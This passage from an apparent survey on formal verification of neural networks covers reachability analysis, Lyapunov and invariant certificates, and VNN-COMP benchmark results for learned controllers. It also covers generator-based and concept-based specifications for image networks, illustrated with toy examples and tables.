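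Requiring all trajectories to be in the goal at a single chosen step avoids the union, but this can fail even when every trajectory visits the goal. It works in the example above because every trajectory has |x| ≤ 0.2 at step 3. Suppose instead that the goal is a state between 0.1 and 0.2. The possible states run from 0.125 to 0.25 at step 2 and from 0.0625 to 0.125 at step 3. Neither range lies entirely inside the goal, and the ranges at steps 0 and 1 are even further away. Yet every trajectory visits the goal, at step 2 if it starts at 0.8 or below and at step 3 if it starts at 0.8 or above. A proof has to let the step depend on the starting state, for example by splitting the starting interval at 0.8.

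### Unrolling the loop into one network

If the time limit is a fixed number of steps, copies of the controller and the plant can be chained into one large network. This resembles self-composition, except that each copy passes its result to the next. A final network calculates the STL score. ReLUs can represent the score exactly if its conditions are piecewise linear, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and the maximum or minimum of two numbers needs only one ReLU, as in the scorers of Boetius and Leue.

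For the toy loop, the resulting network has one input x_0, one output and 21 ReLUs: 6 from three copies of the running example, 8 from the absolute values of four states, and 7 from the minima and maxima. The temporal requirement is now an input-output property, namely that the output is positive for all x_0 between 0.5 and 1. The ReLUs that calculate the maximum encode the union behind "eventually", and a verifier may still have to split on them.

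The unrolled network grows with the time limit. A controller with 300 ReLUs, the size of one ACAS Xu network, contributes 6,000 ReLUs over 20 steps. The plant model must also be in a form the verifier can handle.

Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, use a network for the plant and another for the STL score. The controller itself is ordinary software, such as the program that runs a water tank. They model the system as

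x_{t+1} = N(x_t, u_t) + ε_t,

where N is the trained network and ε_t is its error, for which they assume a known upper bound. Even a small error matters when it recurs at every step. In the toy loop, an error of e per step can raise the state at step 3 from 0.125 to 0.125 + 1.75·e, so the trajectory from 1 is certain to reach |x| ≤ 0.2 in time only if e is at most about 0.043.

Software adds another difficulty because a control program that can take k paths in each round has kᴴ combinations of paths over H rounds. Three paths and 20 rounds give about 3.5 billion combinations. RampoNN computes the range of control signals each path can produce and groups the combinations into a tree. It calculates bounds on the STL score for each group as a whole and discards the group if the lower bound shows that it is safe. A search for real violations concentrates on the remaining groups.

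Both networks in RampoNN use Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLUs. On an interval from l to u, such a polynomial is a weighted average of its coefficients, with weights that depend on x. Its value therefore lies between the smallest and largest coefficients, which gives a bound without splitting. However, a polynomial cannot reproduce the kink of a maximum exactly, so a proof must also allow for the error in the score. Tsujio and colleagues tested the method on the water tank and on a controller for a car engine, and report that it accelerated the search for violations by up to 98.27 per cent. This figure does not measure how often proofs succeed.

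Temporal queries can also involve several agents. According to *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), Akintunde and colleagues (2020) verified systems of agents that perceive through a neural network and choose actions by conventional rules. They write their queries in alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents can bring about. They translate each query into a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

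### Following the reachable states

Another approach keeps the loop as it is and calculates a set of states for each time step. R_0 is the set of starting states, and R_{t+1} must contain every state that the loop can reach in one step from R_t. If each of these sets lies within the safe states, the system is safe up to the last step calculated.

The sets usually contain some states that the system cannot reach, and the next step treats these as reachable. In the toy loop, the resulting error can grow quickly. Suppose a method stores only one interval each for the state and the action, and adds them. From x between 0.5 and 1 and u between −0.5 and −0.25, it obtains a next state between 0 and 0.75.

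| Step | True range of states | Range from separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −0.375 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.0625 to 0.125 | −0.75 to 0.9375 |
| 4 | 0.03125 to 0.0625 | −1.21875 to 1.3125 |

The true range of x halves at every step, but the calculated range grows by 50%. At step 4 the method can no longer prove |x| ≤ 1.2, even though |x| never exceeds 1 on any trajectory from these starting states. This happens because the method keeps separate intervals for the state and the action, so it includes cases that pair a large state with the action for a small one.

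Star sets preserve the connection. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star set as all points of the form

x = c + α_1·v_1 + … + α_m·v_m, with P·α ≤ q,

where c is a fixed centre, the v_i are fixed directions, and the linear inequalities limit the coefficients α. The starting states of the toy loop are x = 0.75 + 0.25·α with α between −1 and 1. The action is then u = −0.375 − 0.125·α, with the same α. Adding the two gives 0.375 + 0.125·α, which is exactly the range from 0.25 to 0.5.

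Star sets remain exact as long as every operation is linear. If a ReLU can be active for some states in the set and inactive for others, an exact method splits the star set in two. If every set is split once per step, 20 steps produce more than a million star sets. An approximate method keeps one set and adds a new coefficient bounded by the triangle relaxation, but the relaxation error carries into the next step. NNV3, a verification tool for MATLAB, offers both methods and handles control loops with linear or nonlinear plants, in continuous or discrete time.

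How much small errors accumulate depends on the loop. Suppose that each step adds an error of at most e and the method tracks everything else exactly. In the toy loop, where every step halves the state, the total error never exceeds 2·e. If each step instead multiplied the state by 1.5, the total error could reach about 113·e after ten steps.

For controllers with two inputs, Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid approximation errors in the network. They divide the input plane into polytopes on each of which the network is a linear function plus a constant, like the two triangles of the running example. The division is the same at every step, so a verifier can reuse it. On three controllers trained by reinforcement learning, their method checked significantly more steps than Reluplex in the same time, and it found a counterexample for one of the controllers. They attribute the advantage to reusing the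 division and handling unions of sets directly.

All of these calculations stop after a finite number of steps, and a proof for 100 steps does not cover step 101. Sometimes, however, the computed sets are enough to prove a property for all time. If the toy loop starts anywhere between −1 and 1, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which is inside the starting range. The same argument applies at every later step, so calculating a single step proves that |x| ≤ 1 always holds.

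### Certificates

The range from −1 to 1 is an invariant of the toy loop. In general, a system is always safe if some set S of states contains every starting state, contains only safe states, and has no step leading out of it. Each of these conditions involves at most one step.

For most systems the right S has a complicated shape. A separate network B can describe it as the set of states with B(x) ≤ 0. If next(x) stands for the state after x, the two conditions that involve S as a whole are

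if B(x) ≤ 0, then x is safe;

if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next(x)) ≤ 0.

A function that proves a claim about a system in this way is called a certificate. To check the second condition, a verifier receives one network that contains the controller, the plant and two copies of B, and outputs B(x) and B(next(x)). A counterexample is a state x with B(x) ≤ 0 and B(next(x)) > 0. These are linear inequalities on the outputs, so an ordinary query can express them even if S is curved or consists of several pieces. The input set is a box of states, and a complete proof must also rule out steps that leave this box.

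An invariant cannot prove that anything ever happens, since a system that stands still also stays inside S. Progress needs a Lyapunov function, which is a function V that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

V(next(x)) < V(x) for every x other than the target.

In the toy loop, V(x) = |x| has this property because every step halves it. If the functions are continuous and the trajectories stay in a closed, bounded region where the condition holds, the state approaches the target. Proving "eventually |x| ≤ 0.2" with a time limit also requires knowing how fast V falls. While |x| is above 0.2, each step lowers V by more than 0.1, so a trajectory from 1 arrives within eight steps. Computing the states directly shows that it arrives in three, so a simple certificate can give a much looser time limit. Proving "A until B" combines both ideas, because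 every step must preserve A and lower V by at least a fixed amount as long as B is false.

Two benchmarks at VNN-COMP 2026 consist of such one-step conditions. In cersyve, the certificates describe safe sets for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each query covers both conditions on B over an entire bounded state space. The proposers note that most benchmarks cover only small regions around data points or part of the state space.

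LSNC-ReLU concerns a Lyapunov function V for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. A small ReLU network approximates the quadrotor's motion, so the query contains no nonlinear functions other than ReLU. A proof therefore applies to this approximation, and extending it to the real aircraft would require a bound on the difference between the approximated and real motion. The queries cover random rings of the form c1 < V(x) < c2, which leave out the target state, where V cannot fall further. A ring is not convex, but a query can express it through limits on the output V(x).

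The following results come from the competition report by Ladner and colleagues. A dash means that the report lists no result for the tool.

| Tool | cersyve: proved | cersyve: refuted | LSNC-ReLU: proved | LSNC-ReLU: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 68 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | 6 | 6 | 68 | 12 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 6 | – | – |
| PyRAT | 5 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| CORA | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| NNV | 1 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
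| SuperSimple | 0 | 6 | – | – |

The best tools solved all 12 queries in cersyve and all 80 in LSNC-ReLU. The time limits were short, totalling about 0.3 hours for cersyve and 0.6 hours for LSNC-ReLU, but the networks are very small. Proofs were harder than refutations. SuperSimple, which does not split cases, found all six violations in cersyve but proved nothing, and only two tools proved any of the Lyapunov queries.

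Half of the cersyve certificates were invalid. The proposers supply a pre-trained and a fine-tuned version for each task, so fine-tuning may have repaired exactly the six that passed, but the published totals do not separate the two versions. All 80 LSNC-ReLU queries concern the same network. A Lyapunov proof needs the condition to hold everywhere in the chosen region, so that region would have to exclude the places where the condition fails in the 12 refuted rings.

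A system may still be safe when a certificate for it is refuted. The range from 0.3 to 1 is not an invariant of the toy loop, because 0.5 leads to 0.25, but the loop is still safe. One can then look for a better certificate, and the full version of cersyve contains training methods for this. If no certificate passes, it remains unknown whether the system is safe. A search along trajectories is then more informative, because any violation it finds in the exact loop is a real failure.

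### Temporal operators that never reach the verifier

A specification language can contain "always" and "until" even if no verified property depends on them. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) defines a language with both operators, as well as "next" and "eventually", and uses it to specify networks that steer a car from camera images.

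The experiments contain five specifications. A generative model supplies the images, and a group of images belongs to each range of steering actions. For images that call for a negative action (a left turn), the output must be at most 0, and for those that call for a positive action, at least 0. The other three require the output to stay between −0.4 and −0.1, between −0.1 and 0.1, or between 0.1 and 0.4 for the matching images. Each of these is an input-output property of a single run. For unaltered images, α,β-CROWN proved all five for both of the networks in the study, in less than a second each. (The results tables mark a proved property as "SAT", whereas at VNN-COMP "sat" means that a tool has found a counterexample.)

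Where "always" does appear in the paper's formulas, it has no effect. One example requires that the smallest and largest steering values over a set of images always lie in the permitted range. These values do not change over time, so the formula means the same without "always". In the English version, "always predicts a right turn" likewise means "for every such image", not "at every moment".

A controller that never steers satisfies both specifications that Parameshwaran and Wang label "safety", because both allow an output of 0, but the car would leave the road at the first bend. The other three specifications rule out this controller, but they do not establish where the car goes either, because the verified system contains no model of its motion. Parameshwaran and Wang leave reachability analysis with such a model to future work.

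### Comparing whole trajectories

A requirement can also relate two trajectories, for example that two states starting at most 0.1 apart always stay at most 0.1 apart. The toy loop satisfies this because every step halves the difference. If the action were u = +0.5·x instead, a difference of 0.1 would grow by half at every step and exceed 5 after ten steps. Both controllers have the same Lipschitz constant, 0.5, so checking the global robustness of the network alone would give the same result for both.

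HyperLTL adds "for all trajectories" and "there exists a trajectory" to temporal logic so that formulas can compare trajectories, and HyperSTL does the same for real-valued signals. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) replaces these phrases with maxima, minima and averages over trajectories. The paper motivates this with a password checker. Strict noninterference forbids any leak, so it rules out even a program that only reports whether a guess was correct. A quantitative version can limit the probability that an attacker's best guess succeeds. For a controller, a similar formula could limit the average distance between neighbouring trajectories for the worst starting state.

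Ahmadian and Torfah check such formulas by sampling. A standard inequality implies that about 26,500 independent samples are enough to estimate an average of values between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence. Maxima are harder to estimate because the sample may miss the worst trajectory, so they use extreme value theory to estimate how much larger the true maximum could be. The results are statistical guarantees rather than proofs for every trajectory. Their experiments concern information leaks in programs and do not test the method on learned controllers.

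## How can a specification describe a scene instead of pixels?

Most of the controllers in the previous section take the state, such as an angle or a speed, as input. A controller that steers by camera takes pixels instead, and nobody has a formula for the set of images it may receive. Researchers therefore train a second network to generate these images from a few numbers, and state the property in terms of those numbers.

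### A generator in front of the network

A generative model, or generator, is a function G that turns a few numbers into an image. Some of the numbers, written s, describe the scene, for example the distance to the car ahead. The others, written z, are called latent variables and account for whatever s leaves out. If N is the network to verify and B is a box of values for s and z, the property is

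for all (s, z) in B, N(G(s, z)) is in Y.

Feeding G's output into N makes one larger network, which a verifier can treat like any other. This network's input set is the box B, which often has fewer than ten dimensions. The set of images that G produces from B can be curved and nonconvex, but nobody has to describe it explicitly.

The running example f can serve as N if x1 and x2 are the brightness values of a picture with two pixels. Suppose that one number t between 0 and 1 describes the scene, and that the generator is

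G(t) = (t, max(1 − t, 0.5)).

As t rises, the picture moves in a straight line from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), and then in another to (1, 0.5). On the first line x1 ≤ x2, so f = x1 + x2 = 1. On the second x1 ≥ x2, so f = 2·x2 = 1. The output is therefore 1 for every picture, and the property "f is between 0.9 and 1.1" is true, although it is false on simpler sets that contain the same pictures.

| Input set | Range of f |
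|---|---|
| The pictures G(t) | exactly 1 |
| The smallest convex set around them | 1 to 4/3 |
| The smallest box around them | 0.5 to 2 |

Since max(1 − t, 0.5) = 0.5 + ReLU(0.5 − t), the joined network needs only one extra ReLU, and its input set is the interval from 0 to 1.

### The taxiing aircraft

Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this construction to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway at 5 metres per second. A flight simulator supplies the view from a camera on the right wing, which the controller receives as an 8 by 16 greyscale image. From these 128 pixel values, the controller estimates the crosstrack position p, which is the distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway. It uses these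 estimates to set the steering angle to −0.74·p − 0.44·θ.

The generator has four inputs: p between −11 and 11 metres, θ between −30 and 30 degrees, and two latent variables. The latent variables are meant to capture what changes as the aircraft moves along the runway, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view. During training they ranged from −1 to 1, but images generated near the ends of this range often had visible defects, so the proof uses only −0.8 to 0.8.

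Katz and colleagues used 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of runway to train the generator as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. Because the usual GAN architecture does not suit most verifiers, they then trained a plain ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate the first generator. They also tried training the plain network directly as a GAN, but it seemed to generate only views between two dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered views that contain a dash.

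The proof follows the reachable states.

1. A grid divides the possible values of p and θ into 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 in total.
2. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values.
3. The equations of motion turn these bounds into a box of possible next states. Every cell that overlaps this box counts as reachable.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give the possible successors of every cell, and following them from the starting cells gives the reachable set at each later time.

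The first property requires the aircraft to stay within 10 metres of the centre line. The proof succeeds for every starting position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. It is inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards and probably has too little time to turn. The second property requires the aircraft to approach the centre line. From any position on the runway and any heading error up to 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks for 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and then stays the same. That region is an invariant, so the result holds for all later times.

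Because the latent variables can take any permitted value at each step, the proof also covers runways whose dashes appear and vanish in an impossible order, which makes it stricter than necessary. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduces a different source of looseness, the separate bounds on state and action. These also spoiled the interval calculation for the toy loop. The paper's method keeps the dependence between state and action and combines two control steps into one calculation. The final reachable set occupied 240 cells, compared with 661 for the original method.

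### What the latent variables stand for

Cai and colleagues also studied a car that must brake before reaching a stopped vehicle. The generator receives the distance and four latent variables, and both the generator and the controller have convolutional layers, which are standard for images. The grid divides distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. Simulations found collisions starting from 3,463 of these cells. By analysing three control steps together, the method proved another 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided. When it analysed one step at a time, it could not prove any cell safe, not even those where the car is far away and hardly moving. The car moves so little in one step that the error from rounding its position outwards to whole cells is larger than the movement itself.

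Each latent variable in this study may vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. If training had drawn the four values uniformly from −1 to 1, as in the taxiing study, only one draw in 100 million would have had all four within this range. The range also has no physical interpretation, so nobody can tell which weather or cars the proof covers.

The cGAN benchmark at VNN-COMP, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, isolates the perception step of a similar problem. A generator produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. The estimate has to stay close to the requested distance as that distance and the latent variables vary within small ranges.

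Two later studies correct for latent variables that have no physical meaning, but in opposite ways. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove these variables, arguing that they force the verifier to allow for far more images than the camera produces. Their generator draws exactly one image for each state. Its training gives extra weight to the pixels that influence the controller, and penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the generated and real images. On a braking task and three small control tasks, the resulting bounds on the signal temporal logic score were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a GAN. However, the property no longer covers changes in lighting or weather.

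Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use a few latent variables, each tied to a physical quantity. The simulator records conditions such as lighting with each training image, and the generator learns to generate the image from the state and these conditions. An engineer can then specify a range of conditions as a box of latent values. The generator reproduced unseen frames more faithfully than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

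Akinwande and colleagues also improved the verification procedure. With the GAN from the earlier braking study, it decided every cell, including the 38 per cent previously left open. With the new generator, it decided more than 80 per cent of cells on a colour version of the task, which nobody had verified before. A cell counts as decided if a proof succeeds or a simulation finds a failure, so these figures do not measure how safe the controller is.

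### Regions labelled by steering action

The generators described so far require the state for each training image, whereas Parameshwaran and Wang's method requires only the steering action. They train a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder network redraws the image from them. Each image is an 80 by 64 pixel greyscale view of a simulated track from the front of a car, and the encoder reduces its 5,120 values to a latent vector of 8. A penalty during training keeps the latent vectors close to a mixture of 16 bell-shaped distributions, which places similar images near one another.

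They use the autoencoder to define input regions.

1. Select the images whose steering action lies in a given range, for example all left turns.
2. Encode them, and keep latent vectors within two standard deviations of the mean for that range.
3. Construct the smallest convex polytope around these vectors and enlarge it slightly in every direction.
4. Attach the controller to the decoder, and prove that every point of the polytope leads to an action in the range.

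The eight coordinates have no names, but the region has a label people understand, such as "left turn". Step 3 is the weak point because the label may not apply to the whole polytope. Parameshwaran and Wang argue that it carries over from the selected vectors because the decoder is continuous, but continuity does not guarantee this. In the running example, f is 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0.5), so both points could carry the label "at most 1", but f is 1.25 at their midpoint. If a latent region contains such a point, its image may call for a different action, and the property would then require the wrong action.

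Step 1 is also ambiguous. In the text, the actions come from the simulator's autopilot, but the formula selects images by the output of the controller under test. With the formula, the controller is correct on every selected image by construction, and the proof only checks the points between and just around those images.

After proving all five properties on unaltered images, Parameshwaran and Wang trained more autoencoders on images with altered brightness or added motion blur. The table shows how many of the five properties α,β-CROWN proved for each controller. A dash means they did not report a test.

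| Change to the images | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness 80 to 120 per cent | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 60 to 140 per cent | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 50 to 150 per cent | – | 3 |
| Blur over 1 or 2 pixels | 5 | 5 |
| Blur over 3 or 4 pixels | 4 | 5 |
| Blur over 5 or 6 pixels | – | 5 |

Four of the five failures concern the same property, which requires a steering value between 0.1 and 0.4 on the matching images. All but one of the proofs took less than a second. Checking brightness changes with a box of pixel values took roughly ten times as long, although the two methods cover different sets of images.

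### Changes learned from examples

A generator can also start from an existing image and alter it. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use this to replace the box in local robustness. Their generator learns from pairs of images, one clean and one changed, for instance by fog. For a clean image x, the input set is

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }.

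Two more networks, μ and σ, give the centre and spread of the latent values typical for x. The number δ therefore limits how far the change may depart from the typical one. The classifier must label every image in S(x) correctly.

Generators of this kind usually end with a sigmoid function for each pixel, or 784 for a handwritten digit. A sigmoid has no straight segments, so a verifier cannot split it into exact linear cases as it does with a ReLU. Wu and colleagues first enclose each curve between two straight lines and search for a counterexample. If the counterexample is spurious, they add a bound made of one or two line segments that excludes it and search again, so they add detail only where a proof attempt has failed. For one pair of networks, the average δ that they could verify rose from 0.139 to 0.157.

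The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they could prove robust within 20 minutes each.

| Data set and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
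| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

At δ = 0.5, robustness is much harder to prove for changes that move a digit's strokes than for changes to its brightness or sharpness. The rows are not strictly comparable, because each generator has its own scale for δ, and an image without a proof may still be robust. The "real-world" shifts in the title are simulated by a program that adds effects such as fog to clean photographs.

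A further experiment with sheared digits shows that proofs can reveal differences between networks with similar accuracy. Two training methods gave almost the same accuracy on generated images, 78.7 and 79.5 per cent. At δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues could prove robustness for 37.0 per cent of the test images with the first method and 73.8 per cent with the second. A method that trained on the expected kind of change reached 86.6 per cent.

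### Camera motion and reworded sentences

MetaRoom's pixel boxes need no learned generator, because its proposers can calculate the view from any camera position using a dense three-dimensional map of each room. The camera movements are tiny. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. If the 56-pixel-wide images spanned 56 degrees, that rotation would shift the scene by 1/4,000 of a pixel. Larger movements would widen the ranges of many pixels at once, and the box would contain every combination of their values.

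Geometry sometimes gives a tighter set. A homography is a simple formula that relates two views of the same flat surface. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses it to derive linear bounds on each pixel from the camera's position, and applies them to a network that classifies runways. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) similarly constructs a map from states to images whose outputs a verifier can bound. Neither method depends on the accuracy of a learned generator. But the homography method needs a mostly flat scene, and Cai and colleagues consider geometric camera models unsuitable for complex scenes.

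Another option is to collect several altered versions of an image and use the smallest convex set that contains them. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) recommends this for changes in brightness, weather or dust on the lens, but not for movement. With movement, the set would include the average of two camera views, which is a double exposure rather than the view from halfway between them.

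Larger camera movements are possible with a weaker guarantee. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) allows rotations of up to 1 degree about three axes, 4,000 times the MetaRoom example, and shifts of up to 1 millimetre in three directions, 100 times the MetaRoom example. It draws camera positions at random from this range and applies a statistical method called conformal prediction. This method uses the sample to set an error limit that new cases exceed only with a chosen probability, so a rare position can still violate it.

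The safeNLP benchmark, which puts boxes around the vectors of reworded sentences, has an encoder but no decoder. Most points in such a box are not the vector of any sentence, so a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any text, whereas a counterexample from a generator is an image a person can look at. This is an example of the embedding gap, the difference between a property of things in the world and the property of vectors that a verifier checks.

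### Images that the generator cannot produce

The main objection to using generators in specifications is that a proof covers only the images the generator can produce. If no setting of the latent variables produces a runway with skid marks, the proof does not establish how the controller reacts to them. Katz and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both acknowledge this limit. A generator can also produce images that no camera would take. These images can cause a proof to fail, but they cannot make the controller look safer than it is.

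One reply is to measure how much the generator covers. For each training image, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce. Their recall score is the share of training images whose closest match is within a chosen distance. The score clearly separated the two ReLU generators and showed which one had left out the dashes. For the better generator, the worst match differed by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But the images came from the same 200 metres of runway as the training data, so the score does not measure coverage of rain, dusk or another airport. Akinwande and colleagues used unseen frames, which is a stronger test, although their frames also come from a simulator.

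For learned changes, Wu and colleagues cite a theorem by Wong and Kolter (2020). If training goes well enough, then with high probability the generator can use latent values of limited size to produce an image within a small distance β of a truly changed one. Wu and colleagues concede that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice.

A distance such as β suggests a second reply, which is to add an error margin. In the two-pixel example, suppose every real picture differs from some G(t) by at most 0.05 in each pixel. The running example has Lipschitz constant 2, so its output on real pictures lies within 2·0.05 = 0.1 of 1. The property "f is between 0.9 and 1.1" then holds for the real camera too. For an image network, this would require proving robustness around every generated image, which is a much larger query. Katz and colleagues leave the combination of generated scenes and pixel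 noise to future work, and Wu and colleagues' property does not include β. Parameshwaran and Wang add a margin to the latent polytope, but the same decoder still draws every image, so this margin cannot include anything outside the decoder's range.

Parameshwaran and Wang also give the third reply, which is to state the assumption openly. They assume that the controller's output changes by at most ε when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real image, and they aim for an ε of about 1 per cent of the output. This is the right quantity to measure because it ignores image differences that do not affect steering. If the bound were reliable, one could narrow the permitted steering range by ε on each side, and a proof for the reconstruction would then extend to the real image. However, the published properties use the full range, and measurements on a finite set of images cannot establish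 ε for every image the car will meet.

Wu and colleagues add that a failed proof helps test the assumption, because people can look at the counterexample and judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. They propose that people regularly check both the counterexamples and the changes the generator has learned. Checking the learned changes matters more after a successful proof, because there is no counterexample to examine.

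## How can a specification use human concepts?

With a generator, a property can describe a scene only through the generator's numerical inputs, such as the distance to the car ahead. Many requirements mention features that have no such number. For instance, an image that shows wheels and metal is more likely to show a truck than a cat, and a self-driving car has to slow down when a stop sign comes into view. Researchers represent such a feature by a function that calculates how strongly it is present in an image, often from the values inside a network. A proof about this function applies to the feature people have in mind only if the function matches their idea of it.

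### What a definition of "has wheels" must supply

Wheels can appear anywhere in an image, at any size and angle, in many colours, and half hidden behind a kerb. Each of these variations changes many pixels, so the images with wheels do not form a box, a polytope or a small union of such shapes. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who could define stop signs in terms of pixels would not need a trained network to recognise them, and Bollig makes the same point about dogs.

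A usable definition of a concept must give an answer for every image in the input set, including images nobody has labelled, and the answer should agree with human judgement. A verifier must also be able to calculate bounds on the definition's output, so in practice the definition is a ReLU network or a linear function. It also needs a threshold above which the concept counts as present, or a way to do without one.

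The two-pixel running example shows what happens when a definition is slightly wrong. Let the concept be "both pixels are bright", that is, x1 and x2 are both at least 0.5, and let the property be "if both pixels are bright, then f ≥ 1". This property is true because x2 + min(x1, x2) is at least 2·min(x1, x2). A real concept would have no formula, only a trained detector, which might be too strict or too loose.

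| The detector returns "yes" if | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| min(x1, x2) ≥ 0.5 | proof | The detector matches the concept |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | counterexample (1, 0), with f = 0 | The detector accepts a picture with a dark pixel |
| min(x1, x2) ≥ 0.9 | proof | The proof leaves out bright pictures such as (0.6, 0.6) |

The generous detector makes verification of a true property fail, and the counterexample shows why. The strict detector is more dangerous because the proof succeeds and nothing in the result shows that pictures are missing.

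### The language Con_spec

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids thresholds by comparing concepts with one another. Its language, Con_spec, has two basic statements about an image x.

- con1 > con2 means that the first concept is more strongly present in x than the second.
- predict(c) means that the classifier gives x the label c.

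Users combine these statements with "not", "and" and "or", which are enough to express "if … then". A classifier satisfies the resulting formula on a set B if the formula is true for every image in B. The language lets users measure the strength of a concept with any function that assigns a number to every image, such as another neural network.

A typical property is

if predict(truck), then wheels > ears.

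Mangal and colleagues regard the formula as a formal explanation because it requires that a classifier that outputs "truck" does so for the right reasons. But the formula does not establish that the wheels caused the output. A classifier that recognises trucks by the road beneath them would also satisfy the formula if the images it labels as trucks show wheels more strongly than ears.

Properties in the other direction need a statement such as "x has wheels". Con_spec defines hasCon(wheels) to mean that wheels are stronger than every other concept on the list. If we take this literally, no image can have two concepts, because wheels would have to be stronger than metal and metal stronger than wheels. One of the paper's examples requires the answer "truck" or "car" for images that have metal and wheels but no ears, and under the literal definition every classifier would satisfy it, since no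 image meets the condition. Mangal and colleagues therefore usually restrict the comparison to concepts that are irrelevant to the image. The requirement about trucks and cats could then become

if metallic > ears and wheels > ears, then not predict(cat).

This still does not express "more likely a truck than a cat", because predict refers only to the top label and cannot compare two labels when neither is the top one.

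### Concept directions and the map to CLIP

An image classifier typically has an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a much smaller head, which calculates the class scores from the embedding. Researchers often represent a concept by a direction in the space of embeddings. *FastCAV* (2025) describes the usual way to find this direction. Researchers collect images that show the concept and random images for comparison, train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of embeddings, and take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. This method requires example images for every concept.

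Mangal and colleagues obtain directions from text instead. They use CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Its training makes the embeddings of an image and a matching caption point in similar directions. The measure of similarity is the cosine,

cos(a, b) = (a·b)/(‖a‖·‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the ordinary length of a. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The strength of a concept then takes three steps to define.

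1. Insert the concept's name into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object". The average of their text embeddings, q, gives the concept's direction.
2. Let w be the classifier's embedding of an image. Use training images to find a matrix M and a vector d for which M·w + d is as close as possible to CLIP's own embedding of the same image.
3. The strength of the concept is cos(M·w + d, q).

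With the map in step 2, both the concept strengths and the class scores depend on the image only through w. Without it, a verifier would have to analyse CLIP's large image encoder as well as the whole classifier. Mangal and colleagues prove that a classifier satisfies a Con_spec property on a set of images exactly when its head satisfies the corresponding property on the images' embeddings, so the verifier can leave out both encoders. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses the same text-derived directions and also learns a map back from CLIP's space to the classifier's.

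### The constraint problem

To check "if predict(c), then con1 > con2", a solver searches for an embedding w that satisfies all of the following constraints.

1. Every coordinate of w lies between a lower and an upper bound.
2. The score of class c at w is at least as high as every other score.
3. z = M·w + d.
4. z·q2 > z·q1 + ε, where q1 and q2 are the two concept directions, scaled to length 1.

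Comparing cosines would divide both sides of the last inequality by ‖z‖, which cancels and leaves a linear inequality. If the head is a single linear layer, the whole problem is a linear program with no ReLUs to split. The solver maximizes ε. A positive maximum is the size of the worst violation, and the property holds if there is no violation.

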